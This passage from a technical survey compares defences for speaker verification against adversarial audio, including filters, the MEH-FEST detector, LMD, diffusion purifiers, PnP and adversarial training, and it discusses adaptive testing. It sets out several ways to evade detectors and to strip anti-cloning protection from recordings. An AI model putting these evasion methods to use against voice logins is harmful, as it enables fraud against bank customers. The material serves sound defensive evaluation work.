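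Real narrowband channels do more harm than this because they also add noise and distortion. In *Robust Channel Learning for Large-Scale Radio Speaker Verification* (2024), ECAPA-TDNN's equal error rate rose by about 1.8 percentage points on wideband radio and 3.8 on narrowband radio. The paper attributes nearly half the loss to the limited bandwidth.

A 4 kHz cutoff is therefore acceptable if the defender retrains the speaker verifier. However, none of these speaker studies included an attack, and Dompteur's results with the band-pass filter suggest that an attacker who knows the cutoff would need little extra noise.

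A hearing-based mask might achieve more, but it is riskier for speaker recognition than for speech recognition, because people and machines use different cues to recognise voices. Zhou and colleagues asked 45 listeners to rate the similarity of two voices from 1 to 5. Two full recordings of the same person scored 4.44 on average, while two recordings containing only frequencies above 8 kHz scored 1.24, although classifiers could still identify speakers from those frequencies. A mask that removes what listeners do not need could therefore remove something the verifier needs, so its effect on speaker verification has to be measured directly.

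## Raise an alarm from energy in the high frequencies

A defender can also inspect the high band instead of removing it. The recogniser then receives the recording unchanged, so the only drawback for ordinary users is an occasional false alarm. The perturbation must stand out in the high band but need not be concentrated there. Clean speech has almost no energy above 7 kHz during pauses, so even a faint perturbation spread evenly across frequencies is easy to detect at those moments.

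### The MEH-FEST detector

Chen turned this observation into a detector for speaker verification called MEH-FEST. It needs no training on attacks and very little computation.

1. Take the STFT of the recording.
2. In each frame, add up the energy above 7 kHz: E = Σ |X(k)|², summed over the frequencies k in that band.
3. Keep only the smallest E of all the frames. This normally comes from a pause.
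4. Raise an alarm if that minimum exceeds a threshold D, set at the mean of the minimum over a set of clean recordings plus three standard deviations.

Taking the minimum prevents false alarms from consonants such as "s", which have plenty of energy above 7 kHz but don't last for the whole recording. A perturbation that covers the whole recording raises the energy of every frame, including the quietest.

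How faint a perturbation can the detector find? Suppose the perturbation is white noise, with independent samples that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Each STFT value is a weighted sum of these samples, with the fading curve w(n) as the weights. The products of different samples average out to zero, which leaves

expected |X(k)|² = σ² · Σ w(n)².

This is the same at every frequency. Adding up the K frequencies above 7 kHz gives

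expected E = K · Σ w(n)² · σ² = 2,057 · σ²

with Chen's settings. The threshold was D = 1.52 × 10⁻⁴, so the expected energy reaches it when

σ = √(1.52 × 10⁻⁴ / 2,057) = 2.72 × 10⁻⁴.

That is about nine of the 32,768 steps in an ordinary audio file. A perturbation with an even spectrum that moves every sample by 0.002 would have 54 times the threshold energy, so an attacker would have to make it 17 dB quieter to avoid an alarm.

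The derivation treats each X(k) as a real variable with a normal distribution, although it is a complex number. This doesn't change the expected energy, but it overstates by a factor of √2 how much the energy at one frequency varies from frame to frame. The more important simplification is using the average energy of a frame, when the detector uses the minimum. Noise with a standard deviation of 2.72 × 10⁻⁴ will have some frames below the threshold, so the true limit is somewhat higher.

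The factor of 2,057 also depends on the STFT settings, so an engineer who reuses the threshold with different settings will get a different detector. With 400-sample frames and the common Hann window, for example, the factor would be about 3,900.

### Results on FAKEBOB and on other attacks

Chen tested the detector on FAKEBOB, using two older kinds of speaker model, Gaussian mixtures and i-vectors. It missed only one of 1,872 attacked recordings, which is impressive. It also raised no false alarms on 120 clean test recordings, but that is too few to show that false alarms are rare. A detector with a true false alarm rate of 2.5% would still raise none on 120 recordings about one time in twenty. At a bank with 10,000 voice logins a day, that rate would mean 250 false alarms a day.

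FAKEBOB is also unusually easy for this detector to catch. At each step, it estimates the gradient for tens of thousands of audio samples from only a few dozen random noise patterns. The estimate is so rough that the perturbation is close to white noise whatever the model. An attack that computes the exact gradient produces a perturbation shaped by the model's sensitivity to different frequencies, and it can also succeed with a fainter perturbation.

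Pu, Song and Wang (2025), in *NCCR*, tested MEH-FEST on two other speaker recognisers. Its AUC was 0.98 to 0.99 on FAKEBOB but only 0.69 to 0.86 on FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner. They don't give the perturbation limits for these attacks, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from quieter perturbations and how much from their spectra. Their own detector adds random noise to a recording and measures how much the network's internal values change. It had an AUC of at least 0.94 on all four attacks but, unlike MEH-FEST, has to be trained on examples of attacks.

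Low volume alone could explain why MEH-FEST would miss a Carlini-Wagner perturbation. In the 2022 comparison of defences for speaker recognition, moving every sample by 0.002 gave an SNR of 28.5 dB, so MEH-FEST's limit corresponds to an SNR of about 46 dB. The Carlini-Wagner perturbations with confidence margins of 0 and 10 were quieter than this limit, yet they fooled the undefended recogniser almost every time.

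### How an attacker can avoid the alarm

Chen also designed two adaptive attacks on MEH-FEST. The first gives FAKEBOB a smaller perturbation budget. The detector then missed 93% of the attacks, but only 42% of the attacks fooled the speaker verifier. The smaller budget therefore hinders the attacker but doesn't make the attack impractical. Between 35% and 42% of the attempts got past both systems, depending on how many of the attacks that fooled the verifier were also missed by the detector, and an attacker who fails can try again with another recording.

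The second adaptive attack leaves the quietest frames untouched and perturbs the rest. This exploits the use of the minimum, and defeated the standard threshold once the attacker skipped 20 or more frames. The perturbation keeps its full strength during the speech, which contains most of the information about the speaker.

Chen responded by resetting the threshold. Lowering it to catch attacks with the smaller budget reduces misses but raises false alarms. The energy grows with the square of the perturbation, so detecting noise with half the standard deviation requires a quarter of the threshold, or 3.8 × 10⁻⁵. Once the threshold falls to the energy of ordinary pauses, the detector starts to reject genuine customers.

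A lower threshold can't detect the second attack if even one quiet frame is left untouched. That frame has the same energy as in the clean recording, so no threshold on the minimum can separate the two. The defender could use, for example, the fiftieth-lowest frame instead of the lowest, but an attacker who knows this can leave more frames untouched. That would at least force the attacker to leave some of the speech untouched too.

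An attacker can evade the detector more simply than either adaptive attack does, by removing everything above 7 kHz from the perturbation. If the perturbation is spread evenly across frequencies, this lowers its power by only 0.6 dB, and MEH-FEST then measures the same energy as before the attack. An attack that hides the perturbation under the speech may also avoid the alarm, even if it wasn't designed to. *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbations for Targeted Attack in Speaker Recognition* (2020) keeps the perturbation below the level that the speech masks, so it can add little energy during a pause.

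### Measure how far the speaker score moves

Another group of detectors looks at the perturbation's effect on the verifier instead of its energy. They process the recording, score both versions against the enrolled voice and raise an alarm if the scores differ by more than a threshold:

|s(x) − s(T(x))| > τ, where T is the processing.

Ordinary speech should keep nearly the same score after the processing, but the score of an attacked recording should change a lot, because a perturbation depends on fine details that the processing is likely to disturb.

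The simplest choice of T is a low-pass filter. The LMD paper uses such a detector as a baseline. The best settings found in a search removed the top 79 of 257 frequencies for the verifier ECAPA-TDNN and the top 120 for Fast-ResNet34, which correspond to cutoffs of about 5.5 and 4.25 kHz.

LMD itself trains a network to choose what to delete. For each recording, the network produces a mask M with a value between 0 and 1 for every point of the STFT. The detector multiplies the STFT by the mask and converts the result back to a waveform. Training minimises

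‖M‖₁ + λ_s · max(0, |s − ŝ| − 0.05) + λ_b · ‖M(1 − M)‖².

The first term rewards the network for deleting as much as possible. The second penalises it if the score of a genuine recording changes by more than 0.05, where ŝ is the score after masking. The third pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1, and setting λ_b to zero allows graded masks. Training requires only genuine speech, and in practice the network learns to delete mostly low-energy points, whether at high or low frequencies.

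The table shows each detector's equal error rate on ECAPA-TDNN, where 50% is no better than guessing. The attack is an iterated version of FGSM that could change each sample by up to 0.00015 over five steps or 0.0015 over fifty. The last column is for perturbations computed on Fast-ResNet34 and used unchanged against ECAPA-TDNN. "Vocoder" is an earlier detector that reduces the recording to features and resynthesises the waveform from them with a neural network.

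| Processing | 5 steps, white-box | 50 steps, white-box | 50 steps, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pass filter at about 5.5 kHz | 24.7% | 5.8% | 52.8% |
| Vocoder | 11.5% | 1.3% | 43.8% |
| LMD, on-off mask | 16.1% | 0.8% | 42.0% |
| LMD, graded mask | 7.7% | 4.1% | 36.3% |

The low-pass filter works much better as an alarm than as a defence, because it only has to move the score noticeably, not restore the right decision. Strong attacks are easier to detect this way because they raise the score more, so it can fall further when the audio is filtered. The learned mask makes far fewer errors than the filter, which suggests that deleting only high frequencies hurts detection. The graded mask also detects most of the 0.00015 perturbations, which are too quiet for MEH-FEST's threshold.

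The gap widens at stricter thresholds. With a threshold that falsely flags 0.1% of genuine recordings, LMD's on-off mask detected 88.4% of a mixture of white-box attacks, and the low-pass filter detected 52.3%.

None of the detectors works well on transferred attacks, partly because most of these attacks failed to fool the verifier and so left little change in its score to detect. When Chen and colleagues counted only the successful ones, the best equal error rate was still about 20%. A successful transferred perturbation usually pushes the score just over the verifier's threshold, so removing it doesn't change the score much.

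Later work used different processing in the same scheme. *Neural Codec-based Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification* compared 15 neural codecs, and DAC gave the highest detection rate. *MDD* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) hides part of the mel spectrogram and has a network fill it in, using a transcript of the speech as a guide. Hiding 10% worked best, detecting 96.9% of white-box PGD attacks at a 5% false alarm rate, compared with 95.0% when nothing was hidden and 76.3% when half was. DAC detected only 65.8% after retraining on the same small speech dataset as MDD, so the codecs' earlier results seem to depend heavily on large training sets.

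### An adaptive attack on LMD that leaves a gap

Chen and colleagues tested LMD against an attacker who knows the mask network and computes the gradient through it. With 50 steps, this attack fooled the verifier 82.8% of the time with the masked recording, but only 3.5% of the time with the original. The verifier's scores for the two versions therefore still differed widely, and LMD's equal error rate was 1.7%, compared with 0.8% for the ordinary attack. With the vocoder, the equal error rate was 12.5%, because the same kind of attack often fooled the verifier with both versions.

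They conclude that attackers cannot beat the verifier with and without the mask at the same time. But the attack did not try to. It raised only the score after masking, although the detector compares two scores. The attacker should instead raise both and penalise the difference between them, for example by minimising

−s(x + d) − s(T(x + d)) + c · |s(x + d) − s(T(x + d))|.

Bai and colleagues found a similar one-sided result with the PnP-Gaussian defence. An attack computed through the defence gave ECAPA-TDNN an equal error rate of 53.3% with the defence in place, but only 1.2% without it. These results show that an attack on one version of the recording may not work on the other. They don't show that an attack on both would fail, and the vocoder's figures suggest that such an attack can succeed for at least some kinds of processing.

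### Filter banks with fine detail at the top

The third approach is to train a classifier on attacked and clean speech, as Nielsen and Tan did with their ordinary and reversed mel filter banks. The classifier is a small neural network that takes half a second of sound at a time, with each frame represented by 20 numbers computed from the logarithms of the band energies.

The reversed filter bank helped most when the classifier faced a type of attack it had not been trained on. A classifier trained on white-box attacks against DeepSpeech and tested on black-box attacks against a system that recognises single keywords had an AUC of 0.576 with the ordinary bank, hardly better than guessing, and 0.946 with the reversed one. When the classifier was trained on the black-box attacks and tested on the white-box ones, the AUC was 0.527 with the ordinary bank and 0.672 with the reversed one. The black-box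 attacks are generally more audible, so a classifier trained on them probably learns to detect cruder changes.

MEH-FEST and LMD avoid this weakness by training only on genuine speech. But a classifier can use patterns across the whole spectrum, and leaving a few pauses unperturbed is unlikely to fool it. Nielsen and Tan found that a reversed-bank classifier trained and tested on speech without the pauses still had an AUC of 0.944. They did not test an attacker who computes gradients through the classifier.

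### Background noise

MEH-FEST cannot tell a perturbation from ordinary hiss. At the speech level used above, white background noise with an SNR of 46 dB reaches its threshold, and many microphones and rooms are noisier than that. The defender can raise the threshold to suit the noise, but then MEH-FEST can only detect perturbations that stand out against that noise. With white noise at an SNR of 30 dB, a perturbation of the same strength would only double the energy above 7 kHz. Low-frequency noise, such as traffic rumble, interferes much less with detection. Playing the recording through a loudspeaker adds noise from the room and both devices, and Chen left that case to future work.

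The filter-bank classifier has the same problem, but less severely because it learns from more than one number. Nielsen and Tan trained and tested it with matching noise. The table gives the AUC on white-box attacks.

| Noise and SNR | Ordinary mel bank | Reversed mel bank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.941 | 0.980 |
| Bus, 20 dB | 0.933 | 0.986 |
| Babble of voices, 20 dB | 0.867 | 0.953 |
| Babble of voices, 0 dB | 0.533 | 0.654 |
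| Kitchen, 20 dB | 0.858 | 0.791 |
| Kitchen, 10 dB | 0.692 | 0.562 |

Kitchen noise has a fairly flat spectrum, so it masks the high frequencies, where the speech is weak and the perturbation would otherwise show. The reversed filter bank then does worse than the ordinary one. A defender who chooses features using quiet recordings could therefore choose the wrong ones for a noisy place.

Detectors that measure a change in score handle faint noise better, because random noise barely changes a good verifier's score. Chen and colleagues added white noise to the genuine recordings at the same SNR as the perturbations, so LMD could not succeed just by detecting noise. When they added background sounds, speech or music instead of white noise, LMD's equal error rate on ECAPA-TDNN was at most 1.4%.

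Larger differences between recordings still affect the false alarm rate. Wang and colleagues tested the vocoder detector on digital and replayed attacks, most of them computed on verifiers other than the one the detector used. It missed 30.0% of the attacks and falsely flagged 5.2% of genuine audiobook recordings and 17.3% of genuine YouTube speech, which has more noise and often more than one voice. Their own detector, which learns what genuine speech looks like and does not use the speaker score, missed 11.2% of the attacks but falsely flagged 19.9% of the YouTube speech.

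### Codecs and telephone lines

None of the studies of MEH-FEST, LMD and filter banks tested a codec or a telephone line in front of the detector, but their designs imply some effects. A traditional telephone line carries nothing above 3.4 kHz, so MEH-FEST measures no energy above 7 kHz and never raises an alarm, however strong the attack. Low-bit-rate codecs that drop the highest frequencies have the same effect. The software should treat an empty high band as a missing measurement, not as a sign that the recording is clean. Otherwise, an attacker could evade the detector by sending telephone-quality audio through the app.

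The low-pass version of the score detector also stops working on a telephone line. A filter with a cutoff of 4.25 or 5.5 kHz has nothing left to remove, so both scores are the same. LMD can still delete weak points below 3.4 kHz, but its network was trained on full-band speech and would need retraining and a new threshold. A codec may also remove part of the perturbation before it reaches the detector, which makes the change in score smaller.

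About three quarters of the bands in a reversed mel bank are above 4 kHz, and these are empty on a telephone line. The defender can compress the bank into 0 to 4 kHz and retrain the classifier on telephone speech, but the perturbation will stand out less, because line noise fills the pauses and speech is much stronger in this range than above 7 kHz.

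## Compare filtering with added noise, learned purification and adversarial training

An attacker who knows about a filter or a high-frequency alarm can move the perturbation to other frequencies. Several defences avoid this weakness because they do not depend on the perturbation's frequency. Added noise relies on the perturbation being fragile enough for louder random changes to disrupt it. Generative reconstruction and diffusion purification rely on a model trained on ordinary speech being unable to reproduce the perturbation. Adversarial training relies on future attacks resembling those used to train the recogniser.

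### Random noise and averaging over noisy copies

In the 2022 comparison, added noise kept a speaker recogniser's accuracy above 75% under PGD, while a low-pass filter left it at 0%. In *FraudWhistler*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared noise and filtering against an attacker who knows the defence. They measured how far processing a recording lowered its similarity to the enrolled voice, on a scale from −1 to 1. The table shows how much further similarity fell for attacked recordings than for genuine ones. Unlike the adaptive test of LMD, this adaptive attack targeted the original and the processed recording at the same time.

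| Processing | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Added white noise | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Codec | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Rounding | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Smoothing | 0.43 | −0.20 |
| High-pass and low-pass filtering | 0.18 | −0.16 |

A negative number means that the processing affected the attacked recordings less than it affected genuine speech. Added noise kept most of its effectiveness at detecting attacks, probably because an attacker can calculate a filter's effect exactly but cannot know the noise in advance.

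Noise is a less reliable defence. Bai and colleagues added white noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every input to the verifier ECAPA-TDNN. Under 50 steps of the momentum attack, this cut the equal error rate from 69.4% to 3.8%. But when they computed the attack through the noise, the rate was 41.6%. The same recordings gave only 2.4% without the noise, so the attack fooled only the noisy version. Wang's attacker had to fool both versions, which is harder.

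Randomised smoothing extends the idea by running the recogniser on many noisy copies and taking the most common answer:

g'(x) = the speaker c with the highest P( g(x + n) = c ), where n is random noise with standard deviation σ.

Adding Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and taking the most common answer can give a mathematical guarantee. If that answer has a probability p above one half, no perturbation with an L2 size below σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can change it, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.2 and p = 99%, the limit is 0.2 · 2.33 = 0.47. Changing every sample by 0.002 in four seconds of 16 kHz audio gives an L2 size of about 0.5, which is slightly above this limit.

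Estimating p requires many copies of each recording. Joshi and colleagues used only one, because using more did not improve their results, so their figures are not guaranteed. They took a network that tells 40 speakers apart and trained it further on noisy speech. With σ = 0.2, its accuracy was 98.0% on ordinary speech and 97.7% under iterated attacks with a limit of 0.01. The same attacks had reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 0%. The noise had to be roughly ten times as strong as the attacker's limit.

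At the speech level used in the 2022 comparison, noise with σ = 0.2 would have more than ten times the power of the speech. A network can evidently still identify which of 40 known speakers is talking through such noise, but it harms verification far more. When Joshi and colleagues put noise with σ = 0.1 and a vocoder in front of a verifier, its equal error rate on ordinary speech rose from 2.2% to 21.3%, compared with 3.1% for the vocoder alone.

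### Rebuilding speech with a generative model

Ordinary speech makes up a tiny part of all possible waveforms, and a generative model trained on speech should produce only sounds from that part. A defender can therefore replace each recording with the model's closest imitation to try to remove the perturbation. Joshi and colleagues tried this with three kinds of model. One searches for the generator input whose output best matches the recording. Another compresses the spectrogram into a code and decodes it, and the third is a vocoder.

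There is no sign that the vocoder helped against an attacker who used its exact gradient. With perturbations limited to 0.01, the 40-speaker network kept 99.5% accuracy when the attacker only approximated the vocoder's gradient, but 0.8% when the attacker used the exact gradient. Adding noise before the vocoder raised accuracy to 86.7%, which is lower than the 97.7% from noise alone.

### Diffusion purification step by step

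A diffusion model learns to turn noise into speech gradually. Purification uses only the last part of that process.

1. Mix the recording x with random noise: x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · ε. Here ε is noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the step number t rises.
2. Stop after a few steps, when the noise has drowned the perturbation but the speech is still clear.
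3. Have the trained network estimate the noise in x_t, and remove part of it to get x_(t−1). Repeat until t = 0.
4. Pass the rebuilt recording to the speaker recogniser.

With one schedule that Bai and colleagues use, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.010 after one step, 0.035 after two and 0.058 after three. Their attacker could change each sample by about 0.0009, so even one step adds noise more than 20 dB louder than the perturbation.

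They then tested whether the rebuilding in step 3 matters, using AudioPure, a purifier of this kind. With AudioPure, ECAPA-TDNN had an equal error rate of 2.9% on ordinary speech and 3.9% under the 50-step momentum attack. Without the rebuilding, the rates were 2.8% and 4.1%, so nearly all the protection against this attack came from the noise. Under an adaptive attack, however, the equal error rate was 10.4% with the full AudioPure and 41.6% with plain noise of about the same strength. The rebuilding may remove something that noise leaves behind, or it may only make the gradient harder for the attacker to use.

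Purification can also change the voice. In *De-AntiFake*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) write that too few steps leave some of the perturbation, while too many obscure details of the voice, which the network then fills in with typical speech. They also found that, in voice-cloning systems' representations, purification moved different speakers closer together and each recording away from its original.

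For ECAPA-TDNN, using three AudioPure steps instead of one raised the equal error rate on ordinary speech from 2.9% to 6.4%. Most of this increase also came from the noise, since the rate was 5.7% when noise was added but the speech was not rebuilt. In an example plotted by Bai and colleagues, most purifiers almost erased a high-frequency detail of the speech, so a purifier can do some of the same damage as a low-pass filter.

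### The Mask Diffusion Detector

Bai and colleagues also tested the Mask Diffusion Detector (MDD), their 2025 alarm described earlier, as a purifier. In training, the software blanks out random patches of the mel spectrogram, each 16 by 16 points, and combines the masked version with noise:

N = x_masked + 0.1 · ε, and x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · N.

Learning to estimate N teaches the network to remove noise and fill gaps. In use, Whisper supplies the transcript that guides the network, and a vocoder turns the rebuilt spectrogram into a waveform. Training used 100 hours of ordinary audiobook speech and no attacked recordings.

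The table shows ECAPA-TDNN's equal error rate on ordinary speech and under PGD with 50 steps, for 1,000 attacked recordings.

| Share of the spectrogram hidden | Ordinary speech | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No purification | 1.4% | 73.2% |
| 0% | 6.0% | 19.2% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 18.0% |
| 25% | 6.2% | 17.6% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 27.6% |
| 100% | 49.4% | 50.0% |

The last row is an extreme case of a changed voice. The transcript gives the network the words but almost nothing about the speaker, so the verifier can do little better than chance.

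An equal error rate of 18% is too high for a voice login, and MDD works better for detecting attacks. Bai and colleagues did not report processing time or test an adaptive attack. Their comparison with other purifiers also depends heavily on how the purifiers were trained. DAP, another diffusion purifier, had an equal error rate of 31.2% on ordinary speech in the MDD tests, but a differently trained version had a rate of 1.65% in the group's 2026 tests.

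### The Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor

If the noise does most of the work, a better choice of noise might do more. In July 2026, Bai and colleagues introduced the Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor (PnP), in which a network examines the recording and predicts a suitable noise pattern u(x). PnP mixes this with random noise:

noise = 0.7 · u(x) + √(1 − 0.7²) · ε.

The version called PnP-Diff combines the noise with the recording as in step 1 of diffusion purification and normally skips the rebuilding. PnP-Gaussian just adds the noise. Training keeps the verifier fixed and minimises

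max(0, m − s(x, x̂)) + max(0, m − s(x, x̂_adv)) + γ · (energy of the noise).

Here x̂ and x̂_adv are the purified versions of an ordinary recording and its attacked copy, s is the verifier's similarity score, and m is 0.9 for PnP-Diff. The first two terms reward noise that keeps both versions close to the original voice. Unlike MDD, PnP needs attacked recordings for training, and these came from PGD attacks on ECAPA-TDNN.

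The test used 4,000 pairs of recordings. The figures are equal error rates for ECAPA-TDNN, except for FAKEBOB's success rate and the speed. Speed is the processing time, including the verifier's, divided by the length of the recording.

| Defence | Ordinary speech | Momentum attack, 50 steps | FAKEBOB success | Adaptive attack, 50 steps | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% | 76.6% | – | – |
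| Noise, σ = 0.01 | 2.95% | 3.80% | 3.1% | 41.60% | 0.006 |
| DAP | 1.65% | 28.15% | 6.4% | – | 0.072 |
| AudioPure, one step | 2.90% | 3.85% | 2.9% | 10.40% | 0.050 |
| PnP-Gaussian | 4.30% | 6.70% | 3.1% | 53.30% | 0.014 |
| PnP-Diff, one step | 1.75% | 4.45% | 3.4% | 11.15% | 0.014 |
| PnP-Diff, two steps | 2.40% | 4.10% | 2.4% | 9.35% | 0.014 |

For ordinary users, one-step PnP-Diff is clearly better than AudioPure or plain noise, and it processes five seconds of speech in 0.07 seconds on a data-centre graphics card. It also worked without retraining on three other verifiers, which had equal error rates between 0.7% and 2.9% when each was attacked separately with the 50-step momentum attack.

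The adaptive results are less reassuring, with error rates of 9% to 11%, seven to nine times the normal rate. A stronger attack would probably raise them further. The adaptive attack stopped at 50 steps, although the ordinary attack kept improving up to 200. Bai and colleagues also do not mention averaging the gradient over several draws of the noise, a standard way to attack a randomised defence. The recordings made to defeat one-step PnP-Diff did more damage to the verifier without the defence than with it, producing an equal error rate of 14.6%, so the attack had probably not reached its full strength.

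One-step PnP-Diff also made attacked speech sound worse, lowering a standard quality score from 3.78 to 1.61. A rebuilding network trained on PnP's noise brought the score back to 3.59, but the equal error rate under the adaptive attack rose to 20.6%. Speaker verification does not require pleasant audio, so a bank could keep the original recording for human listeners and send only the purified copy to the verifier.

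### How much of the original can a defender restore?

These purifiers try to restore the right decision. In their 2025 study of removability, Chen and colleagues asked whether a defender could restore the recording itself. They compared defenders with three levels of knowledge about the attack. An uninformed defender uses general methods such as added noise. A partly informed defender has the attack algorithm and trains a network on pairs of original and attacked recordings. In the fully informed case, the network that creates the perturbations and the one that removes them are trained together.

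The table compares the momentum attack with SSED, a network that produces a perturbation in a single pass. The SNR of each version is measured against the original recording, and anything above 50 dB counts as restored in the study. The equal error rates are for male speakers on the attacked verifier.

| Recording | SNR (dB) | Equal error rate | Word error rate | Pitch correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
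| Original | – | 1.2% | 4.1% | 1.00 |
| Momentum attack | 31.2 | 56.7% | 4.8% | 0.99 |
| … uninformed, added noise | 23.9 | 13.0% | 4.7% | 0.94 |
| … uninformed, vocoder | – | 13.7% | 8.8% | 0.65 |
| … partly informed | 35.1 | 30.7% | 4.5% | 0.95 |
| SSED | 32.4 | 18.6% | 6.9% | 0.99 |
| … uninformed, added noise | 24.1 | 4.9% | 5.0% | 0.95 |
| … partly informed | 42.6 | 1.2% | 4.1% | 1.00 |
| … fully informed | 50.3 | 1.2% | 4.1% | 1.00 |

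Against the momentum attack, added noise moved the recording further from the original but restored the speaker's identity better than the trained network did. A defense can evidently restore the system's decision without restoring the signal. The vocoder restored identity about as well as added noise, but it doubled the word error rate and badly distorted the pitch. An ordinary speech denoiser, trained on background noise, had almost no effect on either attack.

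SSED is easier to undo, probably because one fixed network produces all its perturbations, whereas the momentum attack computes a new one from the gradient for each recording. The fully informed case is of little use to a defender, since no real attacker would help to train the remover. Chen and colleagues also trained an SSED attack and a remover separately, and the remover cut the equal error rate from 24.0% to 1.5%. A defender who can copy such a generator can therefore undo most of its harm without the attacker's help.

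Purification can also undo the perturbations people add to their own recordings to prevent voice cloning, so people who publish protected recordings cannot count on the protection lasting. Tools such as AntiFake add these perturbations so that cloning software produces a different voice. Fan and colleagues tested three such tools against six cloning systems. A speaker verifier accepted only 4% to 15% of the clones made from protected recordings, depending on the tool. After purification with AudioPure, it accepted 60% on average. They then added a second diffusion stage, guided by the sequence of speech sounds, to repair the damage to the voice, which raised acceptance to 71%. When they used approximate gradients to adapt one tool's protection to their purifier, a different verifier still accepted more than 80% of the clones from the one cloning system tested.

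### Adversarial training and its price

Adversarial training changes the recogniser itself. For each batch of recordings, the software computes perturbations against the current model and then adjusts the weights θ to give the right answers anyway:

minimise over θ the average of max L( f_θ(x + d), y ), with the maximum over all d such that |d_i| ≤ ε.

Joshi and colleagues used ten attack steps for every training update. This makes training much slower, but the finished model runs at its usual speed. The table gives its accuracy on the 40-speaker task, where the attack is always computed on the retrained model.

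| Limit ε in training | Ordinary speech | Iterated attack, limit 0.001 | Iterated attack, limit 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100% | 2.3% | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 98.8% | 55.9% | 0.8% |
| 0.001 | 97.2% | 90.3% | 19.8% |
| 0.01 | 70.9% | 66.9% | 39.2% |

With a perturbation limit of 0.001, adversarial training raises accuracy under attack by 88 points and lowers clean accuracy by just under three, which is a reasonable trade-off. At 0.01, the model misidentifies almost a third of ordinary recordings and still fails under most attacks. Training did not converge with larger limits.

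The type of attack used in training also matters. A model trained on single-step FGSM perturbations of 0.1 recognised 96.1% of speakers under that attack but only 46.4% on ordinary speech.

Speech recognisers show a similar loss of accuracy on ordinary speech. The fine-tuning method of Nafez and colleagues raised the average word error rate from 16.4% to 18.9%. But *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports better results on unperturbed recordings for both networks tested, so a defender should measure the loss rather than assume it. The 2022 comparison also combined adversarial training with compression of the recogniser's features, and this combination needs its own adaptive test.

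### The defences side by side

PnP-Diff offers the best balance so far for a speaker verifier that the defender cannot retrain, provided the defender repeats the adaptive test with a stronger attack. If the defender can retrain the model, adversarial training with a small perturbation limit takes little compute to run and is easier to test, because the attacker can compute the model's gradient directly.

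The table combines results from different systems. The equal error rates come from the ECAPA-TDNN tests by Bai and colleagues, with a limit of about 0.0009 for the adaptive attacks. The accuracies for smoothing, the vocoder and adversarial training come from Joshi's 40-speaker task, and the accuracies for the low-pass filter come from the 2022 comparison. The equal error rates cannot be compared with the accuracies.

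| Defence | Assumption | Effect on ordinary speech | Speed | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pass filter at 4 kHz | The harmful part lies above the cutoff | Accuracy 99.8% → 96.9% | Very fast | Accuracy already 0% under non-adaptive PGD |
| Added noise, σ = 0.01 | Random changes spoil the perturbation | Equal error rate 1.25% → 2.95% | 0.006 | Equal error rate 41.6% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.2, with retraining | The recogniser can learn to work in loud noise | Accuracy 100% → 98.0% | One pass per noisy copy | Accuracy 97.7% at a limit of 0.01 |
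| Vocoder | Resynthesis loses the perturbation | Accuracy 100% → 97.0–99.5% | Not reported | Accuracy 36.4% at 0.001, 0.8% at 0.01 |
| AudioPure, one step | Noise drowns the perturbation and a speech model repairs the rest | Equal error rate 1.25% → 2.90% | 0.050 | Equal error rate 10.4% |
| MDD, 10% hidden | Context and a transcript suffice to rebuild the speech | Equal error rate 1.4% → 4.0% | Not reported | Not tested |
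| PnP-Diff, two steps | A network can learn which noise helps the verifier | Equal error rate 1.25% → 2.40% | 0.014 | Equal error rate 9.35% |
| Adversarial training, ε = 0.001 | Attacks resemble those in training | Accuracy 100% → 97.2% | No extra time in use, slow training | Accuracy 90.3% at 0.001, 19.8% at 0.01 |

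## Attack the defence with full knowledge of it, and measure the result

A defence's result under adaptive attack matters most and is the easiest to get wrong. An attack may fail because the defence is strong or because the tester set up the attack badly, and the accuracy figure is the same in both cases.

### Why the tester must assume a fully informed attacker

Security engineers follow Kerckhoffs' principle, which is to keep only a small key secret and assume that attackers know how the rest of the system works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, requires that the defender can easily replace such a secret and that an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. A filter's cutoff fails the second condition, because an attacker who receives scores can add a faint tone at one frequency after another and note where the score stops changing. Fresh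 random noise for every recording meets both conditions, since the attacker may know how strong the noise is but not which values will be drawn next.

In image recognition, weaker tests have often made defences look stronger than they were. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one conference. Seven worked mainly by making the gradient useless to the attacker, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. Two years later, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, but *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented all thirteen that it examined, including one for audio. Many of the original tests had reused an attack built for another defence. The successful attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers. Chen's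 second attack on MEH-FEST was similarly simple, since it only had to leave the quietest frames unchanged.

An adaptive test can also help designers improve a defence. Nafez and colleagues found that training only against the public model's perturbations gave limited protection against an informed attacker, so they added perturbations computed from both models' gradients. This improved protection against the informed attacker but reduced it somewhat against the ordinary one.

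### A linear filter lets the gradient through

Write the filter as a matrix H, so that the recogniser f receives H(x + d) instead of x + d. By the chain rule, the gradient that the attacker needs is

∇_d L( f(H(x + d)), y ) = Hᵀ · ∇_z L( f(z), y ), with z = H(x + d).

Hᵀ is the same filter run backwards in time, and it weakens each frequency by the same factor as H. With a 4 kHz low-pass filter, the part of the gradient at 2 kHz keeps its strength and the part at 6 kHz is almost removed. The attacker only has to include the filter in the gradient computation and run PGD as usual for the search to concentrate on the passband.

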